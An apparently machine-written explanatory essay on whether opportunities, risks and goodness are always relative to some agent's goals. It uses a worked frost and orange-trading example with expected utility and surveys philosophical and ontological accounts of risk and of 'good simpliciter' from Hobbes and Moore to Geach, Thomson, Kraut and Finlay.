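# Opportunity and risk as relative to goals: can outcomes be called good or bad without naming an agent's values?

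## What makes an event an opportunity or a risk?

An opportunity is a chance to gain something and a risk is a chance of losing something, so an event can be either one only for somebody who stands to gain or lose. The same late frost in an orange-growing district can ruin a grower and enrich a dealer who bought oranges before the price rose. Some philosophers hold that every judgement of good or bad refers, often implicitly, to somebody's aims or to some purpose. Others hold that certain outcomes are simply bad, whoever is judging them.

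An event is something that happens, such as a frost. An outcome is the state of affairs the event leads to, such as a half-empty packing shed. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent aims at or prefers, and an agent is anything that has preferences and can act on them, such as a person or a firm. Most agents have many goals and care about some more than others. A utility function represents this by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A high number reflects the agent's preference and is not an endorsement of the outcome, so the utility function of someone who wants a famine assigns a high number to famine.

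Agents rarely know which outcome they will get, so they can evaluate an action by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of o. An action that is equally likely to produce a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, although neither outcome has that utility. The expected utility an agent can attain is that of the best action available to it.

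The goal-relative value of an event is the expected utility the agent can attain with the event, minus the expected utility the agent could attain before it.

### The frost, worked through

Suppose the probability of frost this winter is 0.3. A grower earns 100 if no frost comes and 20 if it does. A trader has bought oranges forward, at a price agreed today for later delivery. She loses 20 in a mild winter and gains 120 in a frosty one, because frost makes oranges scarce. For simplicity, let each person's utility equal their earnings. The grower's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and the trader's is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 120 = 22.

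Now a forecaster they both trust announces that frost is certain. The grower's figure drops from 76 to 20, and the trader's rises from 22 to 120. If the forecaster had ruled out frost, the grower's figure would have risen and the trader's would have dropped.

| | Expected utility before the news | Change if frost is certain | Change if frost is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | 76 | −56 | +24 |
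| Trader | 22 | +98 | −42 |

The definition does not let us add −56 to +98 and conclude that the frost does 42 units of good. Two agents' utility functions usually share no common unit. Here they do, because both are in money, but the 42 is still only the two agents' joint gain and leaves out people who wanted to eat oranges.

### Why an opportunity needs a possible action

The trader has gained a lot from the forecast, yet "opportunity" is an odd word for it, because she signed her contract months ago and now only has to wait. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *What are opportunities and why should they be equal?*, points out that nobody speaks of having an opportunity to receive this month's salary when the money is certain to arrive. Some uncertainty is necessary for an opportunity, but it is not sufficient. In Hansson's view, a lottery ticket gives its holder a chance of riches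 but not an opportunity of the sort that defenders of equal opportunity care about. Nor does a prisoner on death row in Texas have an opportunity for a reprieve merely because the governor may grant one. The choice has to belong to the person who has the opportunity.

Hansson starts from a simple definition, on which a person has an opportunity for some advantage if there is an action that would bring it to her. He then uses examples to add four conditions. First, without the action, the person might go without the advantage. This rules out the Swedish child allowance, which mothers receive whatever they do. Second, a reliable mechanism must connect the action with the advantage. Hansson adds this because of an applicant whom the university has barred from its admissions test. On the logician's reading of "if", the sentence "if she does well in the test, she gets in" is true of her simply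 because she never sits it. Third, the person must know of the mechanism. Suppose a king secretly decides to ennoble everyone who publishes a poem in his honour during his first year, and reveals the rule only when the year is over. Hansson denies that every poet had an opportunity to become a nobleman. Fourth, the person must be able to perform the action. A prisoner who will be freed if he holds his breath for ten minutes does not have an opportunity for freedom if he cannot hold it that long.

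Hansson's condition that the agent must know about the opportunity is the doubtful one. A poet who hears of the decree in January could fairly complain that he had missed an opportunity, which implies that it existed before he knew about it. Hansson wants a concept for comparing how fairly a society treats its members, and a secret rule is worthless for that purpose. A wider definition is better for describing how events affect goals in general. An opportunity for an agent is an event or situation that lets it attain more of what it values if it acts, whether or not the agent has noticed it.

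Suppose the grower can hire heaters for 30 that save the whole crop. Hiring them before he knows the weather would leave him with 70 whether or not there is frost, which is less than the 76 he expects without them, so he waits. Once he hears that frost is certain, he hires them and ends up with 70 instead of 20. The bad news now lowers his expected outcome by 6, instead of by 56 as it did when he had no heaters.

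The heaters also make the forecast worth having. For a grower without them, the possible changes average out to zero: 0.3 × (−56) + 0.7 × 24 = 0. He learns the outcome earlier but can do nothing about it. With heaters available, the average is 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 24 = 15. A perfect forecast offered at any price under 15 is therefore an opportunity for the grower who can hire heaters, but a waste of money for a neighbour with the same trees and goals who cannot.

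Opportunities also vary in size, because being able to do something is a matter of degree. Hansson imagines that he wants a ticket for a popular London concert, and that the only sure way to get one is to queue at the box office on a particular morning. A Londoner and a foreigner can both do this, but the foreigner has a smaller opportunity because he has to make an extra trip. Expected utility captures the difference, since the trouble and expense of the trip count against the pleasure of the concert.

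### Why a risk needs uncertainty

Unlike an opportunity, a risk does not depend on being able to act. The grower without heaters is at risk from frost even though he can do nothing about it, as long as the outcome is still uncertain. *Risk* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the everyday use of the word as covering situations in which something undesirable may happen but is not certain to. It then lists five technical meanings, four of which refer to an unwanted event: the event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The other, from decision theory, refers to choices in which the chooser knows the probabilities.

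For the grower, the unwanted event is frost, which has a probability of 0.3. If severity is measured by the 80 he would lose, his risk, calculated as probability times severity, is 24. For the trader, the unwanted event is a mild winter, which has a probability of 0.7 and would lose her 20, so her risk is 14. Both face the same winter with the same forecast, but each hopes for the event that is a risk to the other. A risk, for a given agent, is therefore the possibility of an event that would lower the value the agent can attain. Once the forecaster declares frost certain, the grower has a loss to plan for instead of a risk.

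Uncertainty alone does not create a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because the species has no poison. Risk in the ordinary sense therefore depends partly on facts about the world. In practice, risk and uncertainty are hard to separate because, as the Encyclopedia also notes, probabilities are rarely known exactly outside textbook cases with fair dice and coins. The frost example makes the same simplification by treating the probability as exactly 0.3.

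### Relative to goals, dependent on belief, a matter of opinion

Discussions of value often run together three claims that the frost example keeps apart.

Because value is relative to goals, a statement such as "the frost is bad" is incomplete until someone adds for whom, or for what purpose. Once completed, such statements no longer conflict, since the grower and the trader can agree that the frost is bad for the grower and good for the trader. Political claims about opportunity can be incomplete in the same way. Stanford University's *The Concept of Equality of Opportunity* presents Peter Westen's influential 1985 formula, which defines an opportunity as a relation between an agent, a goal and some obstacle that does not stand in the way. "All Americans should have a chance at a college degree without the hindrance of racial discrimination" fits the formula, but so does "all whites should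 have a chance at a college degree without the hindrance of gender discrimination", which is a far less attractive ideal. A voter who knows only that a politician favours equality of opportunity therefore knows almost nothing about her policies.

How much an event matters to someone also depends on her beliefs, which can vary while her goals stay the same. Suppose a second grower had an identical orchard and identical preferences but had put the probability of frost at 0.9. Her expected utility was 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so the announcement lowers it by only 8, compared with 56 for her neighbour, even though both will harvest 20. Similarly, Turner (2019) suggests in *Deducing Impact* that people who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would find it enormous news that it will not. It would not be news to everyone else, because they already expect the sun not to explode.

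Turner is explaining why things *feel* like a big deal, and comparing an outcome with prior expectation seems right for that purpose. The comparison works less well as an account of harm. If frost kills the crop while the grower is asleep, his estimate stays at 76 until he wakes. And a frost he had foreseen with certainty doesn't change his expectation, yet it leaves him 80 worse off than a mild winter would have. A figure for goal-relative value therefore means little unless we know whose probabilities it uses and what baseline the outcome is compared with.

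Value can depend on goals and beliefs without being a matter of opinion. Thinking that the frost is good for the grower does not make it so, even for the person who thinks it. If the grower persuades himself that frost will raise his income, he is wrong, as he will see from his accounts. The trader is delighted with the frost, but she is right if she says that it is bad for the grower.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that there are any objective values, but according to an online summary of his book *Ethics*, he accepted that some evaluations are plainly true or false. Flower shows and skating championships have agreed standards, and once a standard is definite enough, whether a contestant meets it is an objective matter. The choice of standard remains subjective. Mackie treated advice in the same way. *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* explains that, in his view, an "ought"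 that rests on what a person wants gets its force from the person's desires and the relations of cause and effect. "You ought to hire the heaters" holds only if the grower cares about his crop and the heaters work. When both conditions are met, it holds whatever he or anyone else thinks of it.

Whether an event serves a goal can depend on how definite the goal is. If the grower wants "a good harvest" and the frost leaves him with less fruit but sweeter, there may be no fact about whether it served his goal until he decides how much fruit he would give up for sweetness. Studying the frost more closely will not settle this, because his goal doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

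### Two questions

Everyone can see whose goals are involved in the frost example, but it is less clear that all evaluation is relative to someone's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) separates sentences like "it is good for him to talk to her" from sentences like "it is good that you came", which name no beneficiary and seem to call something good without qualification, or good simpliciter. Either such sentences implicitly mean "good for someone", or some judgments of good and bad, unlike those of the grower and the trader, are not relative to anyone's goals.

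The other question is whether a machine can carry out evaluations of this kind. It can in the frost example, where every outcome, probability and utility is given and a spreadsheet can do the calculation. Real events don't come with those numbers, and a machine may have no information about what the people around it value. Even a machine with a complete statement of their goals would have to work out where an event leads, and it matters whether that question is decidable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, but the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running, is not.

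## Is anything a risk in itself?

The frost was a risk to the grower because of what he wanted from the winter, and many risk theorists hold that every risk depends on what someone wants. The sociologist Mitchell Dean opens *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (1999) with a blunt statement of this idea by François Ewald, a French theorist of insurance: "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality."

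Ewald claims that nothing is a risk in itself and that there is no risk in reality. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A person is a tenant only in relation to a landlord, but tenants are still real. Similarly, a risk might exist only in relation to somebody's goals and still exist before anybody notices it.

### Three definitions

*Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of every type, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from the expected, whether positive, negative or both, so possible gains count as risks. The grower without heaters expected 76. Frost would leave him 56 below that figure and a mild winter 24 above it, and both deviations are part of his risk in this sense. By this definition, a firm with no objectives would face no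 risks, even if its warehouses stood on a flood plain. Objectives can also differ within one firm. A delayed product launch may make the sales department miss its annual target while giving the engineers the time they wanted for testing.

Rosa (1998), in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, starts from realism, the position that risks are part of the world and not only ideas about it. He defines a risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Sales, Baião and colleagues (2018), in *The Common Ontology of Value and Risk*, find three conditions in this definition. The state of affairs must affect someone's interests, for better or worse. It must also be uncertain, which excludes tomorrow's sunrise, and possible, which excludes turning into a werewolf.

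Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, object that if a risk is a state of the world, we cannot call it high or low, or compare the riskiness of two options. They prefer to define risk as the uncertainty about and severity of an activity's consequences for something that humans value. They disagree with Rosa about what kind of thing a risk is but keep his reference to human values.

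*A relational theory of risk* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2011) describes risk as a relationship between a risk object, which poses the threat, and an object at risk, which has some value to lose. Somebody has to connect the two by working out or imagining how one could damage the other. A wolf is a risk object to a shepherd, but an object at risk to a conservationist who worries that shepherds will kill it. *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk* (von Scheve and Lange, 2023) points out that two people can also share a risk object while fearing for different things. The same frost can threaten a grower's crop and the drivers on the road past his orchard.

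| | What a risk is | Do possible gains count? | Can a risk exist before anyone identifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | An effect of uncertainty on objectives | Yes | Left open |
| Rosa | A situation or event with something of human value at stake | Yes | Yes |
| Boholm and Corvellec | A relationship that somebody draws between a threat and a valued thing | No | No |

The "no" at the bottom right of the table is the controversial entry. In *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, Boholm and Corvellec (2015) illustrate their theory with a case from the Swedish railways. In 2007 and 2008 Boholm sat in on all 23 planning meetings for a stretch of new line near Trollhättan. At one of them, about 15 officials and consultants wrote the risks they could think of on sticky notes. They also noted what each would affect, such as time, money, the environment or trust between partners.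 Somebody asked whether heavy rain during construction should count, and an official replied that the group should concentrate on what the planning could influence. The notes became a list of 125 risks.

The case is good evidence that an organisation's priorities shape its list of risks, but it does not show that a risk begins when somebody writes it down. Rain could have flooded the works whether or not anyone wrote it on a sticky note, and a flood would have delayed a railway that the Rail Administration wanted finished on time.

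### The Common Ontology of Value and Risk

In computing, an ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, written so that people and databases can use terms in the same way. Sales and colleagues built one for risk and concluded, to their surprise, that assessing a risk is a special case of ascribing value.

They use "value" to mean use value, as opposed to price or moral worth. A thing has use value for an agent to the extent that the actions it makes possible for that agent (its affordances) serve the agent's goals. A car's heating system has little use value for somebody who lives where it is warm all year.

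They argue that risk depends on a person's goals. When a woman drops her wallet in the street, it is at risk of theft from her point of view, because she presumably wants to keep her money and documents. For an alert thief, it is an opportunity. The two can agree on every fact, including how likely it is that someone will take the wallet. Value also depends on the person. A pack of cigarettes is worth a lot to a smoker and arguably nothing to a non-smoker.

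Physical facts still matter, because a thing can only help or hurt someone through its dispositions. A disposition, such as fragility, is a property that a thing has because of its make-up and that may show in the right circumstances. Sales and colleagues observe that people call a disposition a capability when they welcome its effects and a vulnerability when they don't. Fragility is a vulnerability in a phone screen but a capability in the glass over a fire alarm, because it lets someone break through in a hurry.

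Technical writers can easily forget whose goals are in question. Security engineers draw attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's aim down into the steps needed to reach it. In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) found that some writers call these steps "undesired events", even though the attacker desires all of them.

Risk also depends on context. Sales and colleagues argue that an object is at risk only through the events it might take part in. To judge the risk of somebody stealing a car, one has to consider the car in a private garage, on the street and in a city with a lot of crime, and then combine the answers. In *On the Semantics of Risk Propagation*, Fumagalli, Engelberg and colleagues give the example of a dropped phone, where the risk depends on the height of the drop and the hardness of the floor as well as on the glass. An object's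 value depends on context too. A jacket is more valuable on a hike because it is light, and more valuable in the rain because it is waterproof.

In the last step, Sales and colleagues argue that value has the same two factors, likelihood and impact, that risk analysts commonly multiply together. A compass app is worth little to a city dweller because she will hardly ever need it, and a two-hour flight is worth more than a four-hour one to a traveller who wants a short trip. For risk, they imagine two investors who put €100,000 and €1 million into the same start-up. The larger investment is riskier because bankruptcy would cost ten times as much, but only if everything else is equal. Impact means impact on goals, so a billionaire who loses the million may suffer less than a retired teacher who loses her entire savings of €100,000.

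Fumagalli and colleagues apply the same idea to software meant to trace how risk spreads through a network. Such programs often pass along only probabilities. In a simplified example, Anna's risk of a car accident is the probability of the accident multiplied by the €500 it would cost her. A program that updates only the probability leaves out the cost, which depends on Anna.

If value and risk both reduce to likelihood and impact on goals, then a risk assessment is a value ascription with two restrictions. First, it covers only events that would set back somebody's goals, while a value ascription can also cover benefits. Second, it covers only events that are possible but not certain, while people also value experiences they have already had. Sales and colleagues also distinguish the agent who makes the assessment from the agent whose goals are at stake. For example, a mother can assess,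 rightly or wrongly, how risky a climbing frame is for her son.

The conclusion depends largely on the initial choice of use value. If value is just usefulness for somebody's goals, and a risk is a threat to value, then every risk must be relative to somebody's goals. A philosopher who thinks some things are good without qualification could accept the ontology as an account of usefulness but deny that it covers everything a risk can threaten.

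### What kind of thing is a risk?

Even if risks depend on goals, it is unclear what a risk is and whether it belongs to the threatening object or to the situation around it. Donato and Barton discuss this in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025), with an example that also appears in their workshop version, published in 2026. Paul is walking under an unstable ceiling that might fall on him, and his enemy Vladimir would like to see him crushed. The instability is a risk for Paul and, in Donato and Barton's view, an opportunity for Vladimir. If an opportunity requires a possible action, Vladimir must also be able to do something, such as keep Paul talking under the ceiling.

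In earlier work, Barton and Grenier identified the risk with the instability, which is a disposition of the ceiling. It counts as a risk for Paul as long as he is averse to what it might cause. If he leaves the room and no longer cares whether the ceiling falls, the instability remains but is no longer a risk for him, just as a person still exists after they stop being a child.

Donato and Barton now prefer to say that a risk is a role, meaning a property that a thing has because of its circumstances and can lose without physically changing. An orange has the role of winner in a fruit competition because a jury chose it, and it loses that role if the jury reverses its decision. The ceiling acquires the role of a hazard when Paul, who wants to stay unhurt, walks underneath. On this view the risk is that role and not the instability, so it disappears if Paul stops caring about being hurt, even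 though the ceiling is still unstable.

Their main argument is based on what Paul is averse to. He does not object to collapsing ceilings as such, and might even enjoy watching one from a few miles away. He wants to avoid being hurt, and his injury is a different event from the collapse even if the two happen at almost the same time and place. A risk should therefore be a property that shows itself in the injury, whereas instability shows itself in the collapse. A defender of the disposition view could answer that Paul is averse to a collapse with him underneath, which the instability may lead to. Donato and Barton accept that the ceiling has both properties, and they allow that the dispute can be seen as one over which property the word "risk" should refer to.

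The choice does affect how many risks there are. If Paul also cares about his clothes, which the debris would ruin, the ceiling still has one instability but two roles, and so poses two risks. Someone listing the risks to Paul would want both entries, but a building inspector would want a single entry for the ceiling and would keep it after Paul had gone home, because somebody else may walk in tomorrow.

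Making risk depend on aversion has an odd consequence, which Donato and Barton accept. Suppose the ceiling is also coated with poisonous paint. Paul dislikes all bodily damage, so the paint is another risk for him. But Donato and Barton say it would be no risk for an agent who minds only being hit by things falling from above. This is easier to accept because such an agent would have to be very peculiar, wanting nothing that poisoning would prevent. Poisoning would stop most people from working, travelling or seeing their friends, so the paint threatens their goals even if they have never thought about poison.

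### Why Paul's knowledge makes no difference

Paul is at risk under the ceiling even if he does not know that it is unstable. The disposition view requires an unstable ceiling and an aversion to what it may do. The role view adds that Paul must be within the ceiling's reach. Neither view requires him to believe anything about the ceiling. He does not even have to be awake, because Donato and Barton treat the aversion as a disposition too. Paul keeps it when he is asleep or in a coma, just as a pianist keeps the ability to play the piano while asleep.

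Aven (2010) describes a split between researchers who think risk depends on the available knowledge and those who think it exists independently of the people assessing it. Paul's case supports the second view, at least on whether there is a risk. An engineer who inspects the ceiling wants to find out whether the people below are safe. If the risk began with her report, never sending her would prevent it. Boholm and Corvellec could reply that a danger existed before the report and became a risk once somebody connected the ceiling with Paul. But then the danger is what Paul has reason to avoid, and it is just as relative to his goals.

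Persson (2003), in *Objektiva risker?*, argues that an account of risk must make sense of how societies try to change the risks they face, as well as how individuals perceive them, and that it must therefore start by treating the objective side of risks as real. Hansson (2010), in *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values*, rejects both the theory that physical facts alone determine risk and the theory that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. The ceiling example supports Hansson's view, because the cracks are a matter of fact but are a threat only because Paul wants to avoid injury.

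Beliefs and evidence matter again when somebody asks how large the risk is. A figure such as 3 per cent might come from an engineer's survey, and a better survey might change it, but Paul's ignorance does not lower it. Sales and colleagues leave open whether likelihoods are frequencies or degrees of belief, and Donato and Barton have yet to add probabilities to their account.

### The risk of dying

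Sales and colleagues argue that even death, presumably the likeliest candidate for an absolute risk, does not destroy value from every perspective. They give the example of a suicide attacker, whose death, from his own perspective, creates value for his terrorist organisation. They use this example to answer the argument that human lives are universally valuable, so any death destroys value.

This is a good reply if "universally valuable" means that every death is contrary to everyone's goals, since one counterexample refutes that. But it does not answer someone who means that a life has value whether or not anyone wants it to continue. She knows that people sometimes profit from a death, and she thinks the terrorists are celebrating something terrible. To answer her, Sales and colleagues need their further premise that value always emerges from achieving goals, which she denies. They call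 this a utilitarian perspective, but the classical utilitarians thought happiness was good no matter whose it was or whether anyone was aiming at it.

Even in this example, the attacker may lose something, since he may value his life and sacrifice it for something he values more. In the ontology, value combines benefits with sacrifices, as when an airline passenger reaches her destination but gives up the fare.

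The same example supports a better argument. The attacker plans to die, so for him the uncertain and unwelcome event is that the bomb fails and he survives. Similarly, for a hospital patient who has signed an order refusing resuscitation, the risk is that a doctor who has not seen the order will revive her. If a risk is a threat to what a person wants, then death is not a risk for everyone who may die. Examples of what people want cannot settle whether such a death also destroys something whose value does not depend on anyone's goals.

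The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analysts commonly measure the severity of an accident by the number of people killed. They can use this shortcut without asking what each person wanted because nearly everybody wants to go on living, but they are still choosing what to count. If they counted lost years of life instead, an accident at a primary school would rank far above an equally likely one that killed the same number of people in a nursing home. They could not decide which measure to use by learning more facts about the two accidents.

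### Plants

A plant can be harmed but may not want anything. It seems natural to say that a tree on an uninhabited island is at risk from fire, even though no human values the tree, it has no objectives for uncertainty to affect, and it is probably not averse to burning.

Donato and Barton raise this difficulty themselves. They suggest that burning is bad for a plant given its goal of staying alive, but that it is debatable whether plants can desire or avoid anything. Partly for this reason, they give only a sufficient condition for risk, which is that a role exists because of an agent's aversion to its possible effects. Their analysis therefore leaves room for risks that have nothing to do with what anybody wants.

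We could treat the tree's risk as a figure of speech, as when a driver says that cold starts are bad for the engine. Or we could hold that a living thing has interests even if it has no desires. The fire would then be a risk for the tree, so Ewald could still say that nothing is a risk in itself. But the fire would threaten the tree's health and survival, not a goal in the sense of something an agent aims at or prefers.

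## Can an outcome be good without being good for someone or for some purpose?

Someone who says it is bad that the island burned may mean that the fire was not only bad for the trees but bad regardless of what anybody wanted or any living thing needed. Thomas Hobbes thought that nothing could be bad in that way. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that a man calls "good" whatever he desires and "evil" whatever he hates, and that these words always relate to the person who uses them, because nothing is simply and absolutely either. He thought that the sovereign or an agreed judge could set a common standard inside a commonwealth, but that nobody could derive one from the objects themselves.

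Baruch Spinoza held a similar view. In the preface to Part IV of his *Ethics* (1677), he observed that the same music can be good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner and neither good nor bad for a deaf person. He kept the words "good" and "bad" because he wanted to give people a model of human nature to aim at, and he called things good if they help people approach it. Unlike Hobbes, who used "good" for what a person happens to desire, Spinoza tied the word to a purpose that he recommended to everyone.

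G. E. Moore is the best-known opponent of this tradition. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and he thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Tucker defends Moore in *Simply Good*. On Tucker's account, Moore thought that some things are good because of their own nature and would still be good if nothing else existed. Moore held that this goodness cannot be defined in other terms, and that the rest of ethics depends on it because the right action is the one that makes the world as good as possible. If nothing is good simpliciter, that view has no basis for calling any action right. The same problem threatens consequentialism in general, the view that people ought to do whatever would have the best results.

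### Good as a kind of thing

In 1956 the British philosopher Peter Geach made a famous argument against Moore based on grammar. He observed that some adjectives can be separated from their nouns and others cannot. If one person can tell that a distant object is red and another can tell that it is a car, together they can conclude that it is a red car. "Big" is different, because a big flea is a flea but not a big thing. Geach called words like "big" attributive and argued that "good" is always one of them. Calling someone a good burglar does not mean that the person is good and is a burglar. On this view, when a speaker says only "that is good", the hearer has to work out which noun the speaker has in mind, and if there is none, the speaker has said nothing.

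In *Geach on 'Good'*, Pigden replies with the example of a nuclear missile. A person can think the missile evil even if it does everything missiles are supposed to do. She does not mean that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon. Geach could suggest that she means it is a bad peace-keeping device. Pigden answers that its failure to keep the peace might be her reason for calling it bad, but is not what she means by "bad".

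He also denies that only philosophers talk in this way. In *1066 and All That*, a 1930 spoof of school history, a Good King can be a Bad Man, and almost anything, from a person to an Act of Parliament, can be a Good Thing. The joke worked because history teachers did speak like that. As Pigden notes, though, something was a Good Thing roughly if it helped liberty and democracy, or helped Britain to be "Top Nation". The example supports less than Moore needs, because the teachers still had a purpose in mind when they used "good" without a suitable noun.

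Tucker replies that a word can be attributive in some sentences and not in others. A famous philosopher may be unknown to nearly everyone outside universities, so calling her a famous philosopher does not imply that she is famous. Barack Obama, however, is simply famous. If "famous" can be used in both ways, so can "good", and Geach's examples of cars and burglars show only that "good" is often attributive. This seems right, but it shows only that grammar allows things to be good simpliciter, not that anything is.

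### Good states of affairs

A follower of Moore could also accept Geach's demand for a noun and supply "state of affairs". Somebody who says "it is good that you came" seems to be praising a state of affairs, so perhaps to be good simpliciter is to be a good state of affairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Geach and Philippa Foot rejected this because states of affairs are too thin a kind. Umbrellas are for keeping off the rain, so anyone who knows what an umbrella is has a fair idea what a good one is like, but knowing that something is a state of affairs doesn't give us a similar idea of what would make it good.

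Geach said the same about events, using the murder of Julius Caesar as his example. The murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. We can also ask whether the murderers acted well or badly, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad event. Tucker sides with Moore but agrees that the kind "state of affairs" sets no standard of goodness. He concludes that Moore's goodness cannot be goodness as a member of a kind.

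Foot offered another reading, on which such sentences leave unstated whom something is good for. A host who says "it is good that you came" may mean that it is good for her or for the other guests. Later philosophers have extended Foot's idea to people in general, reading "friendship is good" as roughly "friendship is good for people."

Foot also suspected that good simpliciter would have to be built into the nature of things, independently of all living beings. Cosker-Rowland (2015) answers in *In defence of good simpliciter* that this confuses the question of which things are good with the question of what makes it true that they are good. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing that is good simpliciter, because ideally rational people would judge it to be so. Goodness would then depend on human judgement, but "pleasure is good" would not mean "pleasure is good for the judges".

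### Good in a way

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher who developed Geach's argument, held that all goodness is goodness in a way. Things can be good at tennis, good for cats or good to use in teaching logic, and being good for someone is another of these ways. She objected to good simpliciter, or goodness that is not goodness in any way, mainly because nobody knows how to find out whether something has it. On her view, a person who knows what a ham sandwich is can easily learn what makes a good one, but would not know what to look for in something that was supposed to be simply good.

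Cosker-Rowland replies that philosophers have proposed many standards, such as producing pleasure, or being something that everyone would desire for its own sake if fully informed. People disagree about which is correct, but they disagree just as much about what makes a good film or a good person. If disagreement showed that nobody grasps the standard, it would also show that nobody grasps the standard for a good person, which Thomson did not want to say.

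The comparison with films helps Thomson's opponents less than it seems to. One viewer wants a film to frighten him and another wants it to make her think, so they rank the same films differently, as a believer in relative goodness would expect. Good persons are a harder case for Thomson, because people who disagree about what makes a good person usually do not think that each of them could be right relative to what they want from people.

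Thomson accepted that "famous" can stand alone, because everyone knows that being simply famous means being well known. She argued that nothing similar explains "simply good". It cannot mean "good in some respect or other", because everything is good in some respect. Tucker adds that even a thing offered as an exception would be good as a counterexample. He answers Thomson that Moore's goodness is a primitive concept, which we grasp through its connections with other concepts. Any two things with the same inner nature have the same amount of it, and a thing that has it would keep it if it existed alone. These principles describe how intrinsic goodness would behave, but they do not help us tell whether a particular thing has it. Tucker thinks we should accept or reject the concept according to how well Moore's whole system works, so he cannot use the concept as independent evidence for the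 system.

### Good for someone

Richard Kraut, in *Against Absolute Goodness*, grants that it makes sense to call something good simpliciter but argues that nothing is. He thinks that whatever is good is good for someone. One of his arguments is that treating pain as bad simpliciter leads to double counting. The pain that smoking causes is bad for the smoker. If it were also bad simpliciter, she would apparently have two reasons to avoid it. But there seems to be only one reason, and adding a second would give the pain too much weight.

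In reply, Cosker-Rowland borrows an example from Derek Parfit. If a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best, a patient has two reasons to take it, not three, because "best" only sums up the other two. Similarly, the smoker's reason is the pain, and calling the pain bad for her, or bad simpliciter, refers to that reason without adding to it. This convincingly answers the charge of double counting, but it also shows how little good simpliciter contributes in such cases. To see whether it contributes anything, we need a case in which something is good although it is good for nobody.

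Cosker-Rowland suggests a counterexample to Kraut's view. Suppose a rainforest is good simpliciter, and the only person who would benefit from its survival is an evil man whom nobody cares about. We still seem to have a reason to hope that it survives. But the rainforest's survival is also good for the animals that live there, so Kraut can explain the hope without good simpliciter. Another of Cosker-Rowland's examples avoids this problem. Suppose Ludwig Wittgenstein would have had a better life if he had not been a philosopher, and his philosophy has never done anyone any good. According to Cosker-Rowland, we would still have strong reasons to be glad that he wrote it, because it is so insightful. Anyone who shares that reaction has some evidence against Kraut, though Kraut could reply that people are so used to benefiting from insight that they admire it even when it benefits no one.

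### Good for an end

Paul Ziff (1960) and Stephen Finlay (*Confusion of Tongues*, 2014) proposed a single account of all these uses. On their end-relational theory, "good" always describes how something relates to an end, which is usually unstated. In "good for Jack", the end might be Jack's happiness. In "a good knife", it is cutting, the usual purpose of knives. If the sentence doesn't indicate the end, the hearer has to infer it from the conversation. A review of *Confusion of Tongues* in *The Philosophers' Magazine* explains Finlay's "good" as having properties that serve whichever ends are salient in the conversation.

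Finlay states the relation in terms of probability. Gregory (2015), in another review of *Confusion of Tongues*, summarises the idea roughly as the claim that to call something good is to say that it makes some outcome more likely. This claim is closely related to goal-relative value.

Suppose two people are walking home on a showery evening, each with a 0.5 chance of arriving dry. Each has a companion who holds an umbrella over them, which raises the chance to 0.9. The first walker is wearing a new suit and wants to stay dry. If her utility is 1 when she arrives dry and 0 when she doesn't, her expected utility equals her chance of arriving dry, which is 0.9 with the umbrella and 0.5 without it. The umbrella therefore has a goal-relative value of +0.4 for her. The second walker has spent the day in a hot kitchen and wants to get wet. The umbrella cuts his chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1,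 so its value for him is −0.4.

The same calculation works for any end. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the goal-relative value of an event F is

P(e | F) − P(e | not F),

where e is the end. Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, defines an act as conducive to an end if the first of these probabilities is higher than the second, given the background circumstances. An event is therefore good relative to an end exactly when its goal-relative value is positive for an agent who cares about that end and nothing else.

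The example depends on the companions insisting. If the second walker's companion had only offered the umbrella, he could have declined it and kept his 0.5 chance of a soaking, so the offer would not have left him worse off. Goal-relative value depends on what the agent can do about an event, while Finlay's definition only compares probabilities with and without it.

The two ideas also differ in what they are relative to. As Gregory points out, Finlay's ends can be any outcomes, including ones that nobody has as a goal. An umbrella is good for staying dry even in a town where everybody loves the rain. A utility function could assign 1 to being dry and 0 to being wet, but nobody in the town would have those preferences. On the end-relational theory, then, an outcome can be good without being good for anyone, but only relative to some end.

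### Why moral talk does not sound relative

People who say that slavery was bad do not seem to be saying that it made something less likely. Finlay's explanation relies on the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker uses it to do. In Gregory's example, a man is kicking a photocopier, and a bystander tells him that to make it scan, he has to log in first. Her sentence only states a fact about the machine, but she is also recommending that he log in, because they both know what he wants. If a speaker does not mention an end, her hearers will normally assume that she wants it herself. That is why moral statements reveal so much about the speaker's own concerns.

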